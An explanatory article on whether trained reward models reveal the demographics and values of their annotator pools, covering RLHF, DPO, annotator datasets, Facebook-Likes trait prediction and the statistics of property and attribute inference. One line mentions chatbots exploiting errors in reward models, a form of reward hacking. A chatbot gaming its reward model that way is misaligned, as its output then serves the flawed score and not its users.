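# Recovering the values and demographics of annotator pools from trained reward models

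## What a reward model is and what it could reveal about the people who trained it

A reward model is a language model that assigns a single score to a response to a prompt. People compare responses written by a chatbot, and developers train the reward model to predict which ones people prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

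The people who compare the answers form the annotator pool. Their age, country, religion and politics may all affect which answers they prefer. Developers do not normally give the reward model these facts, but the model in effect summarizes the pool's choices, so it may carry traces of who the annotators were and what they valued. Whether anyone can recover those traces from a finished model depends first on what information training preserves.

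### From a choice to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one the annotator preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another chatbot's reply, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

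A label like this contains no score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the gap between two scores. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. Then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

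Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa reply 2.0 and the Zuma reply 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5) = 1/(1 + 0.223) \approx 0.82$, so the model predicts an 82% chance that an annotator prefers the Ramaphosa reply.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Over $n$ pairs, that means minimizing the loss

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big).$$

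The example pair adds about 0.20 to the sum, since $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. Had the annotator picked Zuma, the pair would have added 1.70 and pushed on the gap about four and a half times as hard, in the other direction. If a hundred people judge the same pair, the pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the share who chose each reply. A gap of 1.5 would therefore result if 82 of them always chose Ramaphosa and 18 always chose Zuma, or if each of them chose Ramaphosa 82% of the time. The formula cannot distinguish these cases because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

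The model's prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither, so the data cannot fix their absolute level. A researcher therefore can't learn anything about the annotators from a score of 7.3 for a religious reply without comparing it with the score of another reply to the same prompt.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model (the base model), replacing its final output layer with one that outputs a single number. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, represents a prompt and its response as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the new layer computes a weighted sum of them. If developers trained only that layer, training would amount to logistic regression on the difference between the lists for two responses. Usually they train the rest of the network too, starting from the base model's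 existing leanings.

### From the score to the chatbot

The reward model's scores then steer a chatbot, typically one that has already learned from human-written demonstrations. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Left unchecked, the chatbot may find odd responses that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting chatbot, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The new chatbot $\pi$ is the one that maximizes

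$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two chatbots' probabilities differ and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is simple to write down:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\tau}.$$

Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows how training can amplify a modest preference. If the starting chatbot would write two replies equally often, and their scores differ by 1.5 as before, then at $\tau = 1$ the new chatbot writes the favored reply about 4.5 times as often as the other. At $\tau = 0.5$ it writes it about 20 times as often. In that case, a preference that 82% of annotators shared leads the chatbot to choose the favored reply over the other about 95% of the time, which is one reason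 to care who the annotators were.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Its inventors turned the solution above around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the chatbot:

$$r(x, y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the scores of two replies to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only that difference, so a developer can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. Anyone who can compute a reply's probability under both the starting and the finished chatbot can still calculate its reward, up to the term that depends on the prompt. The question of what a reward reveals about annotators therefore also applies to chatbots trained with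 DPO.

### Working backwards

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows the whole path from person to model. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply offers comfort through the user's faith, and another gives secular advice about healing taking time. An annotator's religion may incline her to choose the first. Her label is merged with thousands of others, and a reward model is trained on them to score replies. An investigator then runs the model on a probe, a fixed set of inputs to score, and finds that it scores the spiritual replies higher. The investigator infers that the pool of annotators leaned religious.

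Each of these steps can go wrong. The annotator may have liked the spiritual reply because it was warmer or shorter, and a secular majority may have outvoted her anyway. The dataset may not have included such a pair at all. Zhang and colleagues stress that if the chatbot supplying the replies hardly ever writes a spiritual one, the dataset cannot record a preference about it. Or the base model may have favored spiritual replies before it was trained on any labels. This makes the task an inverse problem. Training on a given pool's labels from a given base model produces one reward model, but many other pools and base models could have produced roughly the same one. A fact about the pool is identifiable only if no other set of causes would have produced the same result.

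The difficulty depends on what the investigator wants to know. The easiest thing to find is which values the model rewards, for example whether it scores spiritual replies above secular ones. Probing can settle that, at least for the kinds of prompts tested, without any claim about people. Estimating the make-up of the annotator pool, such as the share who were religious, is more ambitious. It means recovering a statistic of the training set, which privacy researchers call property inference, and it requires every link in the chain to hold.

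An investigator might also want to learn about a single annotator, such as whether a particular worker was religious (attribute inference) or whether that worker's labels were in the training data at all (membership inference). One person usually contributes very little. In the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, the median annotator made 67 of 233,319 comparisons, or about 3 in every 10,000. But a small share does not guarantee privacy, because the investigator may already hold some of the person's prompts or choices, and neural networks can memorize individual training examples.

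### Resemblance and provenance

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to separate the first target, resemblance, from the second, provenance. Resemblance is a match between a model's preferences and a group's opinions, whatever caused it. Provenance is the source of a preference, which might be the annotators, the base model or the written instructions the annotators followed.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven openly available reward models scored the answer options of American opinion polls with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models agreed best with people from the American South who had less formal education. This does not show who labelled the training data, because the comparison did not involve the labellers. One of the seven models, UltraRM, comes from the project behind UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4. Labels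 from GPT-4 can resemble the views of a Southern respondent even if no Southerner took part in the labelling.

Conversely, devout annotators might leave no sign of their faith in a reward model trained on their choices if they only compared secular replies or replies about spreadsheets. Showing whose choices trained a model therefore requires evidence from outside the finished model, and the clearest kind is a dataset that records who made each choice.

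### Two datasets that record who labelled

Such datasets are uncommon. A widely used collection from the AI company Anthropic has about 169,000 comparisons by 115 people but doesn't record who made each one. Developers have published summary demographics for some annotator pools. OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, and DICES, a set of safety ratings, include some information about contributors. PRISM and Community Alignment are the most useful here because both link each person's profile to their general preferences between chatbot replies.

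| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| People | 1,500, of whom 1,396 held conversations | 3,603 |
| Countries | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | United States, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Judgment | A rating from 1 to 100 for each reply | A choice of one reply from four |
| Size | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 rated replies | 233,319 comparisons |
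| Share not in English | About 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| Main traits reported | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, country, political orientation |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid them £9 an hour. They matched their British and American samples to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller country studies elsewhere. Participants first filled in a survey that asked for their demographics, a description of their values in their own words, instructions for an ideal AI, and ratings of how much they cared about qualities such as factuality. They then had live conversations, normally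 six: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them and two on something controversial in their community.

Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the number, and continued with the chatbot they had rated highest. From then on, they rated two replies per turn, both from that chatbot. Researchers can turn these ratings into preference pairs, with four ratings yielding up to six pairs. The sample is broad for the field, but about 65% of participants are white, half are non-religious, and 42% were born in the United States or Britain.

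For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labeling company at rates from $28 to $90 an hour. The annotators' instructions were to use their own opinion and ignore what the company or others might value. This matters for recovering annotators' values and demographics because many commercial projects have annotators apply a rulebook, so their labels partly reflect whoever wrote the rules. Annotators first judged replies to ready-made prompts and then wrote their own. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how annotators disagree over identical text. In PRISM, nearly everyone wrote their own prompts, so differences in taste are harder to separate from differences in topic.

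The replies in Community Alignment all came from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the researchers told to write several replies at once that "represent diverse values". They had found that ordinary sampling gives annotators little to disagree about. On everyday prompts, only 15% of four-reply sets included a reply that leaned towards traditional values, averaged over the models they tried. Asking for diversity raised that to 60%. A trait such as religiosity therefore has more chances to show up in these labels than in those of most other datasets.

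PRISM's survey did not include a question about politics, and Community Alignment's breakdowns do not include religion, so a researcher can check a probe for either trait against only one of the two datasets. A pool can look representative on the usual demographics and still lean one way on values. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. They recorded political orientation but did not balance for it, and about 34% of the subset's American members called themselves left-leaning and 15% right-leaning.

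These records make it possible to train a reward model on people whose traits are known, then check directly for those traits in the model. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) came close to this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same small model on 25 random selections of annotators from each dataset, using about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from a balanced, English-only part of Community Alignment. For every pair, they compared how well the models predicted the annotator's choice with and without that pair in the training data. A large difference means that the models had to memorize the pair, because training on other people's choices was not enough to predict it.

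In Community Alignment, choices by people with at most a secondary education stood out because the models predicted them much worse when those annotators were absent from training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or topics that would explain this, and they conclude that the models memorize this trait through the group's prompts and preferences. This suggests that a group can have its own distinct effect on a model. But nearly all of these annotators joined in the second recruitment wave, which Zhang and colleagues ran to reach people the first had missed, so the effect could come from the wave instead of education. The researchers also knew who had made each choice, which an outsider with only the finished model would not. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of the models' behavior was which of the 21 chatbots had written the reply, a factor that had little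 to do with annotators' backgrounds.

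## What a person's choices reveal about who they are

An investigator can learn about an annotator pool from a reward model only if different kinds of people prefer different replies. If men and women made the same choices, no method could recover the share of women from the labels, let alone from a model trained on them. The best-known evidence that choices reveal personal traits comes from social media, where researchers have predicted traits from what people click on.

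### Traits from Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers who used a Facebook personality-test app called myPersonality. They collected each volunteer's Likes, which are clicks of approval for pages about things such as bands, films, products and jokes. They built a table with a row for each person, a column for each of 55,814 pages, and a 1 wherever the person had liked the page. They then used singular-value decomposition to summarize each row as 100 numbers, each capturing a pattern of pages that tend to be liked together. Finally, they fitted regressions to predict each trait from these numbers and tested them on people left out of the fitting.

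For traits with two categories, the reported accuracy is how often the model, given one person from each category, correctly identified which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Trait | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight (men) | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Christian or Muslim | 82% |
| Gay or straight (women) | 75% |
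| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 65–73% |
| Parents together or separated before the person was 21 | 60% |

Predicted age correlated with actual age at 0.75. For openness to experience, a personality trait, the correlation was 0.43, not far below the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they take the same questionnaire twice. It was 0.39 for intelligence and only 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

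Few of the Likes revealed a trait directly. For example, fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page. The model relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears, that one group liked slightly more often than another. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. A choice can therefore carry information about a trait even when it isn't about that trait. In principle, an annotator's preference for bullet points could help predict her age.

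The 88% for men is how often the model could pick out the gay man from a pair of one gay and one straight man, not the share of all men it classified correctly. Only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay. If the scores of gay and straight men form bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that flags 80% of the gay men also flags 20% of the straight men. Because there are so many more straight men, about 85% of the men flagged would be straight.

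The sample also came entirely from people who had installed a personality app. *facebook likes predict personality* (2013), a blog post, objected that such people are probably an odd subset of Facebook users, and that people who declare a trait may like different things from people who keep it private. This matters most for politics, where the researchers had usable profile entries for only 9,752 people, about one in six, and the model may do worse on people who chose not to state their views.

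*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions from Facebook Likes with the judgments of friends. The 86,220 volunteers took a 100-item personality questionnaire. The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and their Facebook friends' judgments at 0.49. According to *Facebook's Infection*, a University of Cambridge news release about the study, the model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The comparison somewhat favored the computer because the researchers had fitted the model to scores from the long questionnaire, while the friends filled in a 10-item form and had no such training.

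Pooled results are more modest. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarizes two meta-analyses of personality prediction from social media. One found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait, and the other found an average of about 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation between people.

Likes also reflect things about a person that demographics miss. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding this data to demographics explained a further 6 to 16% of the variation in income. Researchers have similarly found that annotators have consistent habits, but that demographics explain little of them.

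### Traits and labels

A Facebook user chooses which pages to Like from tens of thousands, while an annotator picks one reply from two or four, on a subject they may not care about. The median volunteer in the 2013 study had 68 Likes and the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, but each comparison carries far less information than a Like.

Most research on annotators also works in the opposite direction, predicting labels from traits. It still bears on recovering traits, because the link is equally strong both ways. A single label that demographics barely help to predict will therefore reveal little about demographics. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that group A picks the warmer of two replies 55% of the time and group B picks it 45% of the time. Someone who knows a person's group can guess her choice correctly 55% of the time, and someone who knows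 her choice can guess her group correctly just as often.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, looked for such a link among 5,002 Americans who had rated online comments for toxicity. Their basic model gave every annotator a final layer of her own, on top of a language model that all of them shared. They then added layers for groups, so that everyone of the same gender, age band, education level or sexual orientation shared one. As a control, they shuffled people between groups at random. The real groups gave no statistically significant improvement over either the basic model or the shuffled one. For women, the score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with them and 62.41 with shuffled groups. (The score is macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.)

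Orlikowski and colleagues relate this to the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each of its members. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, a particular white annotator may not be.

This experiment does not show that groups label alike, because the model was trained on each annotator's own ratings, which may already reflect any effect of age or gender. Each annotator had about 22 ratings, some of which the researchers set aside for testing. A better test is to predict the labels of people whose ratings were not used in training.

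In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five datasets, in which 2,614 American annotators had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Each version received either the text alone or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both. When the texts were new but the annotators had appeared in the training data, demographics improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. When the annotators were new, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

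The small gain for familiar annotators came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test set. When many people shared a combination, demographics gave no consistent gain. The model had apparently learned to use rare profiles to identify individual people, and had learned little about how groups such as older women rate texts.

These results may not hold for every kind of text. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found the opposite in 2023. Demographics improved their predictions, and annotator IDs made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. Group differences tend to be larger when the text concerns the group, as when LGBTQ annotators rate homophobic comments. An average over five general datasets could hide strong signals on a few topics, and an investigator who can choose topics would start with those.

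Since IDs are so useful, annotators must have consistent habits, and people with similar habits might have similar backgrounds. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had a model learn a list of numbers (an embedding) for each annotator, and added a second embedding that averages the labels the annotator gave to other texts. The two embeddings together raised the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, from 47% to 65% on a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators. When the researchers sorted these annotators into five clusters by the second embedding, the most common demographic features differed between clusters.

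That is suggestive, but Deng and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye, and they could make the comparison in only one of their five datasets with many annotators. The second embedding also depends only on how often someone used each label, so the clusters may reflect habits such as avoiding "very negative". Preference pairs leave little room for this kind of habit, since the label only marks which of two replies the annotator picked. The embeddings did not improve accuracy for annotators the model had not seen in training, and in the sentiment data they lowered it from 44% to 38%.

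In *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024) tried to predict annotators' demographics from a short survey. It covered matters such as which forums they used, whether they had seen toxic content and whether they thought technology improves people's lives. The annotators came from the same toxicity project as those in the 2023 study. The model predicted gender correctly for 63% of them, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common gender. For political stance, the figures were 48% and 40%. For LGBT status, the model was right only 38% of the time, far below the 81% for always guessing the majority.

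The model predicted race correctly 47% of the time, which Jaggi and colleagues compare with 9% for always guessing the most common race. That baseline is hard to believe, because there would have to be more than ten racial groups for the largest to make up only 9%. The race result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Survey answers also differ from labels. Jaggi and colleagues examined embeddings that a model had learned while predicting toxicity ratings, and the demographic groups did not separate. This was a weak test, because those embeddings had barely improved the rating predictions. Still, the result suggests that harmless-looking survey answers published alongside a dataset may expose annotators more than their labels do.

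Unlike these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) looked at choices between chatbot replies. Its project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, talked to two anonymous chatbots by sending every message to both, and then picked a winner or declared a tie.

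The researchers ranked 28 chatbots for each group and measured how far the ranks moved from the overall ranking. Ranks moved by an average of 2.8 places when people were grouped by age, but only 1.5 by political affiliation and 1.3 by ethnicity. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth between the same age groups. People 55 and over also declared ties in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

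Age therefore seems the most promising of these traits to look for in preference data. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference between age groups, since ethnic groups of similar size differed much less. But ranks exaggerate small differences, because many of the lower-placed chatbots were nearly tied. Participants also chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may come from what older and younger people talked about. Preferences differed less by political affiliation, which an auditor might care about more.

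### How much one person's choices can show

The example of groups A and B shows how far such small differences can go. Each time someone picks the warmer reply, the odds that she belongs to A are multiplied by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Each time she picks the other reply, the odds fall by the same factor. Starting from even odds, the number of choices by a member of A that should bring them to 19 to 1, which is 95% confidence, is

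$$n = \frac{\ln 19}{(0.55 - 0.45)\,\ln(0.55/0.45)} \approx 147.$$

The denominator is the average change in log odds per choice, about 0.020. After 147 choices, the evidence would still point to the wrong group by chance for about 11% of people. After 67 choices, the median in Community Alignment, that figure would be about 21%.

This calculation assumes that every member of A has exactly the same 55% chance of picking the warmer reply, and that each choice is independent. Real people differ. Suppose instead that individual rates vary around each group's mean with a standard deviation of 0.15, so that some members of A pick the warmer reply 40% of the time and others 70%. Unlimited choices would then reveal a person's own rate perfectly, but not her group. The best rule is to assign everyone above 50% to A and everyone below to B. The cutoff lies 0.05 from each group's mean, a third of a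 standard deviation, so the rule is right for

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{0.15}\right) \approx 63\%$$

of people, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Someone whose rate is exactly 55%, and who is thus perfectly typical of A, gives odds of only 1.25 to 1 in favor of A, because plenty of people in B have that rate too. An investigator who ignored individual variation would have claimed 19 to 1 after 147 of her choices. This is the ecological fallacy in numerical form.

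Observing more choices of the same kind can't raise accuracy above 63%, but observing different kinds of choice can. If groups A and B differed by the same amount on 25 tendencies that were unrelated within each group, combining the tendencies would let us classify about 95% of people correctly. This is roughly why Facebook Likes, which cover thousands of topics, can reveal so much about a person. A preference dataset of mostly coding questions would offer far fewer separate tendencies to combine.

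### Why a pool is easier to read than a person

A signal that is almost useless for judging one person can still be informative about a pool, because individual quirks cancel out. A pool of 1,000 annotators who each make many choices should pick the warmer reply 52% of the time if 70% of them belong to A, and 48% of the time if only 30% do. The standard error of the pool's average is about $0.15/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.005, so the two rates are roughly eight standard errors apart. An investigator who saw the choices could tell the two pools apart with near certainty while still misclassifying more than a third of the individuals.

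The finding that demographics hardly improve predictions for new annotators counts against attribute inference, but not necessarily against property inference. A difference of a point or two per label would be too small to notice in an accuracy score for individuals, but could still show up clearly in the average of a large pool.

However, the investigator must already know how often each group picks the warmer reply. Suppose she takes rates of 55% for A and 45% for the other group from an earlier survey, but annotators from A actually pick the warmer reply 53% of the time. A pool that is 70% A will then average 50.6%, and she will estimate that it is 56% A. Hiring more annotators would not correct this. Such errors are likely, because people who do paid labelling may differ from others of the same age, gender and politics, much as the users of a personality app may differ from other Facebook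 users.

Other traits can mislead her in the same way. If older people also prefer warmer replies, an older pool looks like one in which A has more members. HUMAINE found that preferences varied more with age than with politics, so an investigator estimating a pool's politics needs to account for its age. She can do that only if the groups differ in more than one kind of choice.

### Labels that express no stable preference

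The example also assumes that people have settled rates of preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators do not. They draw on a long tradition in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People who hold no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

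Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two datasets, using pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. One PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a similar request in different words at 0.

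They then classified 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM in which the prompt, reply and chatbot were all identical. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes, mostly about content that people have little reason to prefer or dislike, such as greetings. Another 32% were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. For example, one person gave a rating of 87, and later 54, to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

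The 44 cases had already been selected for inconsistency, so the 57% figure does not mean that 57% of all labels are empty. The PRISM sample is also unusual, because it includes only people who typed nearly the same prompt twice. The median annotator in it was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, but only 20% of all pairs were inconsistent, so more consistent people must have supplied most of the pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differed in meaning, so a gap between the ratings could be justified. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

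The effect of unstable labels on trait inference depends on what those labels are like. If they are coin flips, they weaken the signal. If 20% of labels in each group are random, rates of 55% and 45% become 54% and 46%, and the number of choices needed for odds of 19 to 1 rises from 147 to about 230. If half are random, it rises to about 590. That is far more than a typical annotator makes, but a pool with hundreds of thousands of labels still has enough. If everyone were equally random, the 63% ceiling would not change, because the spread between individuals would shrink as much as the gap between groups.

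Ghafouri and colleagues provide some support for assuming that choices are equally random across groups of annotators. In PluriHarms, demographic, ideological and psychological variables explained little or none of why some annotators were more inconsistent than others. They could not rule out small effects, but it does not look as though one group answers at random while another answers carefully.

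The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. An investigator might therefore mistake a pool's inconsistency for permissive values. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale, since someone who rates everything near 100 can't contradict herself by much. Either way, how permissive a pool looks is poor evidence of its politics or religion unless the investigator can also check how consistent its members were.

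People may also look less stable in their ratings on a scale than in their comparisons. A participant who feels generous one day and strict the next will give the same reply different ratings. Reward models trained on PRISM usually learn from pairs of replies rated in the same turn, and a general shift in generosity doesn't change which reply in a pair is rated higher. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes easier than answering the survey questions Converse studied.

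The objection weakens claims about values the most, because a claim that the pool values neutrality requires its members to hold that value from one day to the next. Guessing someone's age from her choices requires only that the choices correlate with age, whatever the reason for them, just as liking "Curly Fries" could predict intelligence without expressing a view about it. Even a preference formed on the spot can reveal a trait if people of different backgrounds tend to think of different considerations.

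Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't fully settle whether their choices reflect their values, because each may consistently interpret the same word differently from the others. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If older people more often read the word one way, their labels will help reveal the pool's age, but an investigator could still mistake a difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

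## What survives when many people's choices are merged into one score

Much of the information about the annotators disappears when developers pool their labels to train one reward model. More would survive if one person supplied every label. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied an annotator who chooses exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and proved that the best-fitting reward captures her preferences completely. Raising $e$ to the power of the reward gives the weight she puts on each possible output, up to a constant factor. In a simulation, an artificial annotator with two favorite regions on the number line chose one number from each of 32,768 pairs, and a small network trained on those choices recovered both regions.

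Dumoulin and colleagues warn that the same training could go wrong when annotators have diverse viewpoints. The simplest case has two groups of annotators and one preference pair.

### Different pools, same score

Suppose the pair consists of a warm reply and a cool one. A share $p$ of the labels comes from group A, whose members pick the warm reply at rate $a$. The rest come from group B, whose members pick it at rate $b$. The chance that a randomly drawn label comes from A and favors the warm reply is $pa$, and the chance that it comes from B and favors the warm reply is $(1-p)b$. The pooled rate is therefore

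$$m = pa + (1-p)b.$$

With enough labels, training settles on the score gap at which the predicted probability equals $m$, which is $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$. The make-up of the pool affects the gap only through $m$, and very different pools can share the same $m$:

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.60, \qquad 0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.60.$$

Both pools produce a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$, although A supplies 60% of the labels in one and 30% in the other. If both groups pick the warm reply 60% of the time, any share for A from 0 to 100% would produce the same gap. A's share therefore can't be determined from the gap, and collecting more labels would only measure $m$ more precisely.

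An investigator who already knows $a$ and $b$ can solve for the share:

$$p = \frac{m - b}{a - b}.$$

For the pool with rates of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives $(0.60 - 0.30)/0.50 = 0.6$, the correct value. But the formula divides by the difference between the groups' rates, so a small difference magnifies any error in $m$. If the rates are 0.55 and 0.45, an error of 0.05 in $m$ becomes an error of 0.5 in $p$. An evenly mixed pool then has $m = 0.50$, and an investigator who measures 0.55 will conclude that everyone belongs to A. Near an even split, an error of 0.05 in $m$ corresponds to an error of only 0.2 in the score gap. Stopping training a little early could easily cause an error of that size.

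Even a perfect estimate of $p$ measures a share of labels, not people. If members of A make up 40% of the annotators but each labels twice as many pairs as each of the others, they supply 57% of the labels.

### Asking more questions

A natural remedy is to look at many preference pairs instead of one. If the investigator doesn't know the groups' rates, this does not help, because each new pair adds one measured rate and two unknown ones. If she does know them, she can combine the pairs by least squares:

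$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_k (a_k - b_k)(m_k - b_k)}{\sum_k (a_k - b_k)^2}.$$

If the groups differ by 0.1 on every pair and the errors in $m_k$ are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of $\hat p$ falls from 0.5 with one pair to 0.05 with 100 pairs.

Errors that affect all the pairs in the same way don't average out. Suppose the rates are again 55% and 45%, and training stops when every score gap is half as large as it should be. A pool made up entirely of A then yields $m \approx 0.525$ on each pair and appears to be 75% A, however many pairs the investigator uses. She could correct for this by training shadow models with the same procedure on pools of known make-up, but only if she knows the procedure.

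An analyst can also mistake one trait for another, even with extra pairs of replies. Suppose that older people pick the warm reply 60% of the time and younger people 40%, and that religion makes no difference. If 70% of the religious people in a survey are older, compared with 30% of the secular people, then religious people will pick the warm reply 54% of the time and secular people 46%. A pool of entirely secular annotators, 70% of them older, will also pick it 54% of the time. Comparing that rate with the survey would therefore suggest that every annotator is religious, when none of them is.

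Even when age and religion affect the answers to two questions differently, those questions may not separate the two traits well. Suppose the answers to one question shift by 20 points between an all-young and an all-old pool and don't change with religion, while the answers to another shift by 20 points with age and 5 with religion. Subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of age, but a wholly secular pool and a wholly religious one then differ by only 5 points, so an error of that size is enough to confuse them.

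### Information that the labels have and the scores lack

Raw labels can sometimes reveal groups that the reward model does not. Suppose two questions each have a spiritual and a secular reply. In one pool, half the annotators choose the spiritual reply both times and the other half choose the secular reply both times. In another, everyone picks at random. Each question splits 50–50 in both pools, so a reward model learns the same scores from either. But the two choices match for everyone in the first pool and for only half the people in the second, so someone who could see which labels came from the same person could tell the pools apart.

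*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) reviews earlier methods for separating groups with different rankings, several of which need multiple comparisons from the same user or the same type of user. The paper studies the harder case of anonymous pairwise comparisons, where the groups might still be recoverable if each follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Five replies to one prompt form ten pairs, which give ten measurable rates. Two groups have four score gaps each, which together with the share $p$ makes nine unknowns.

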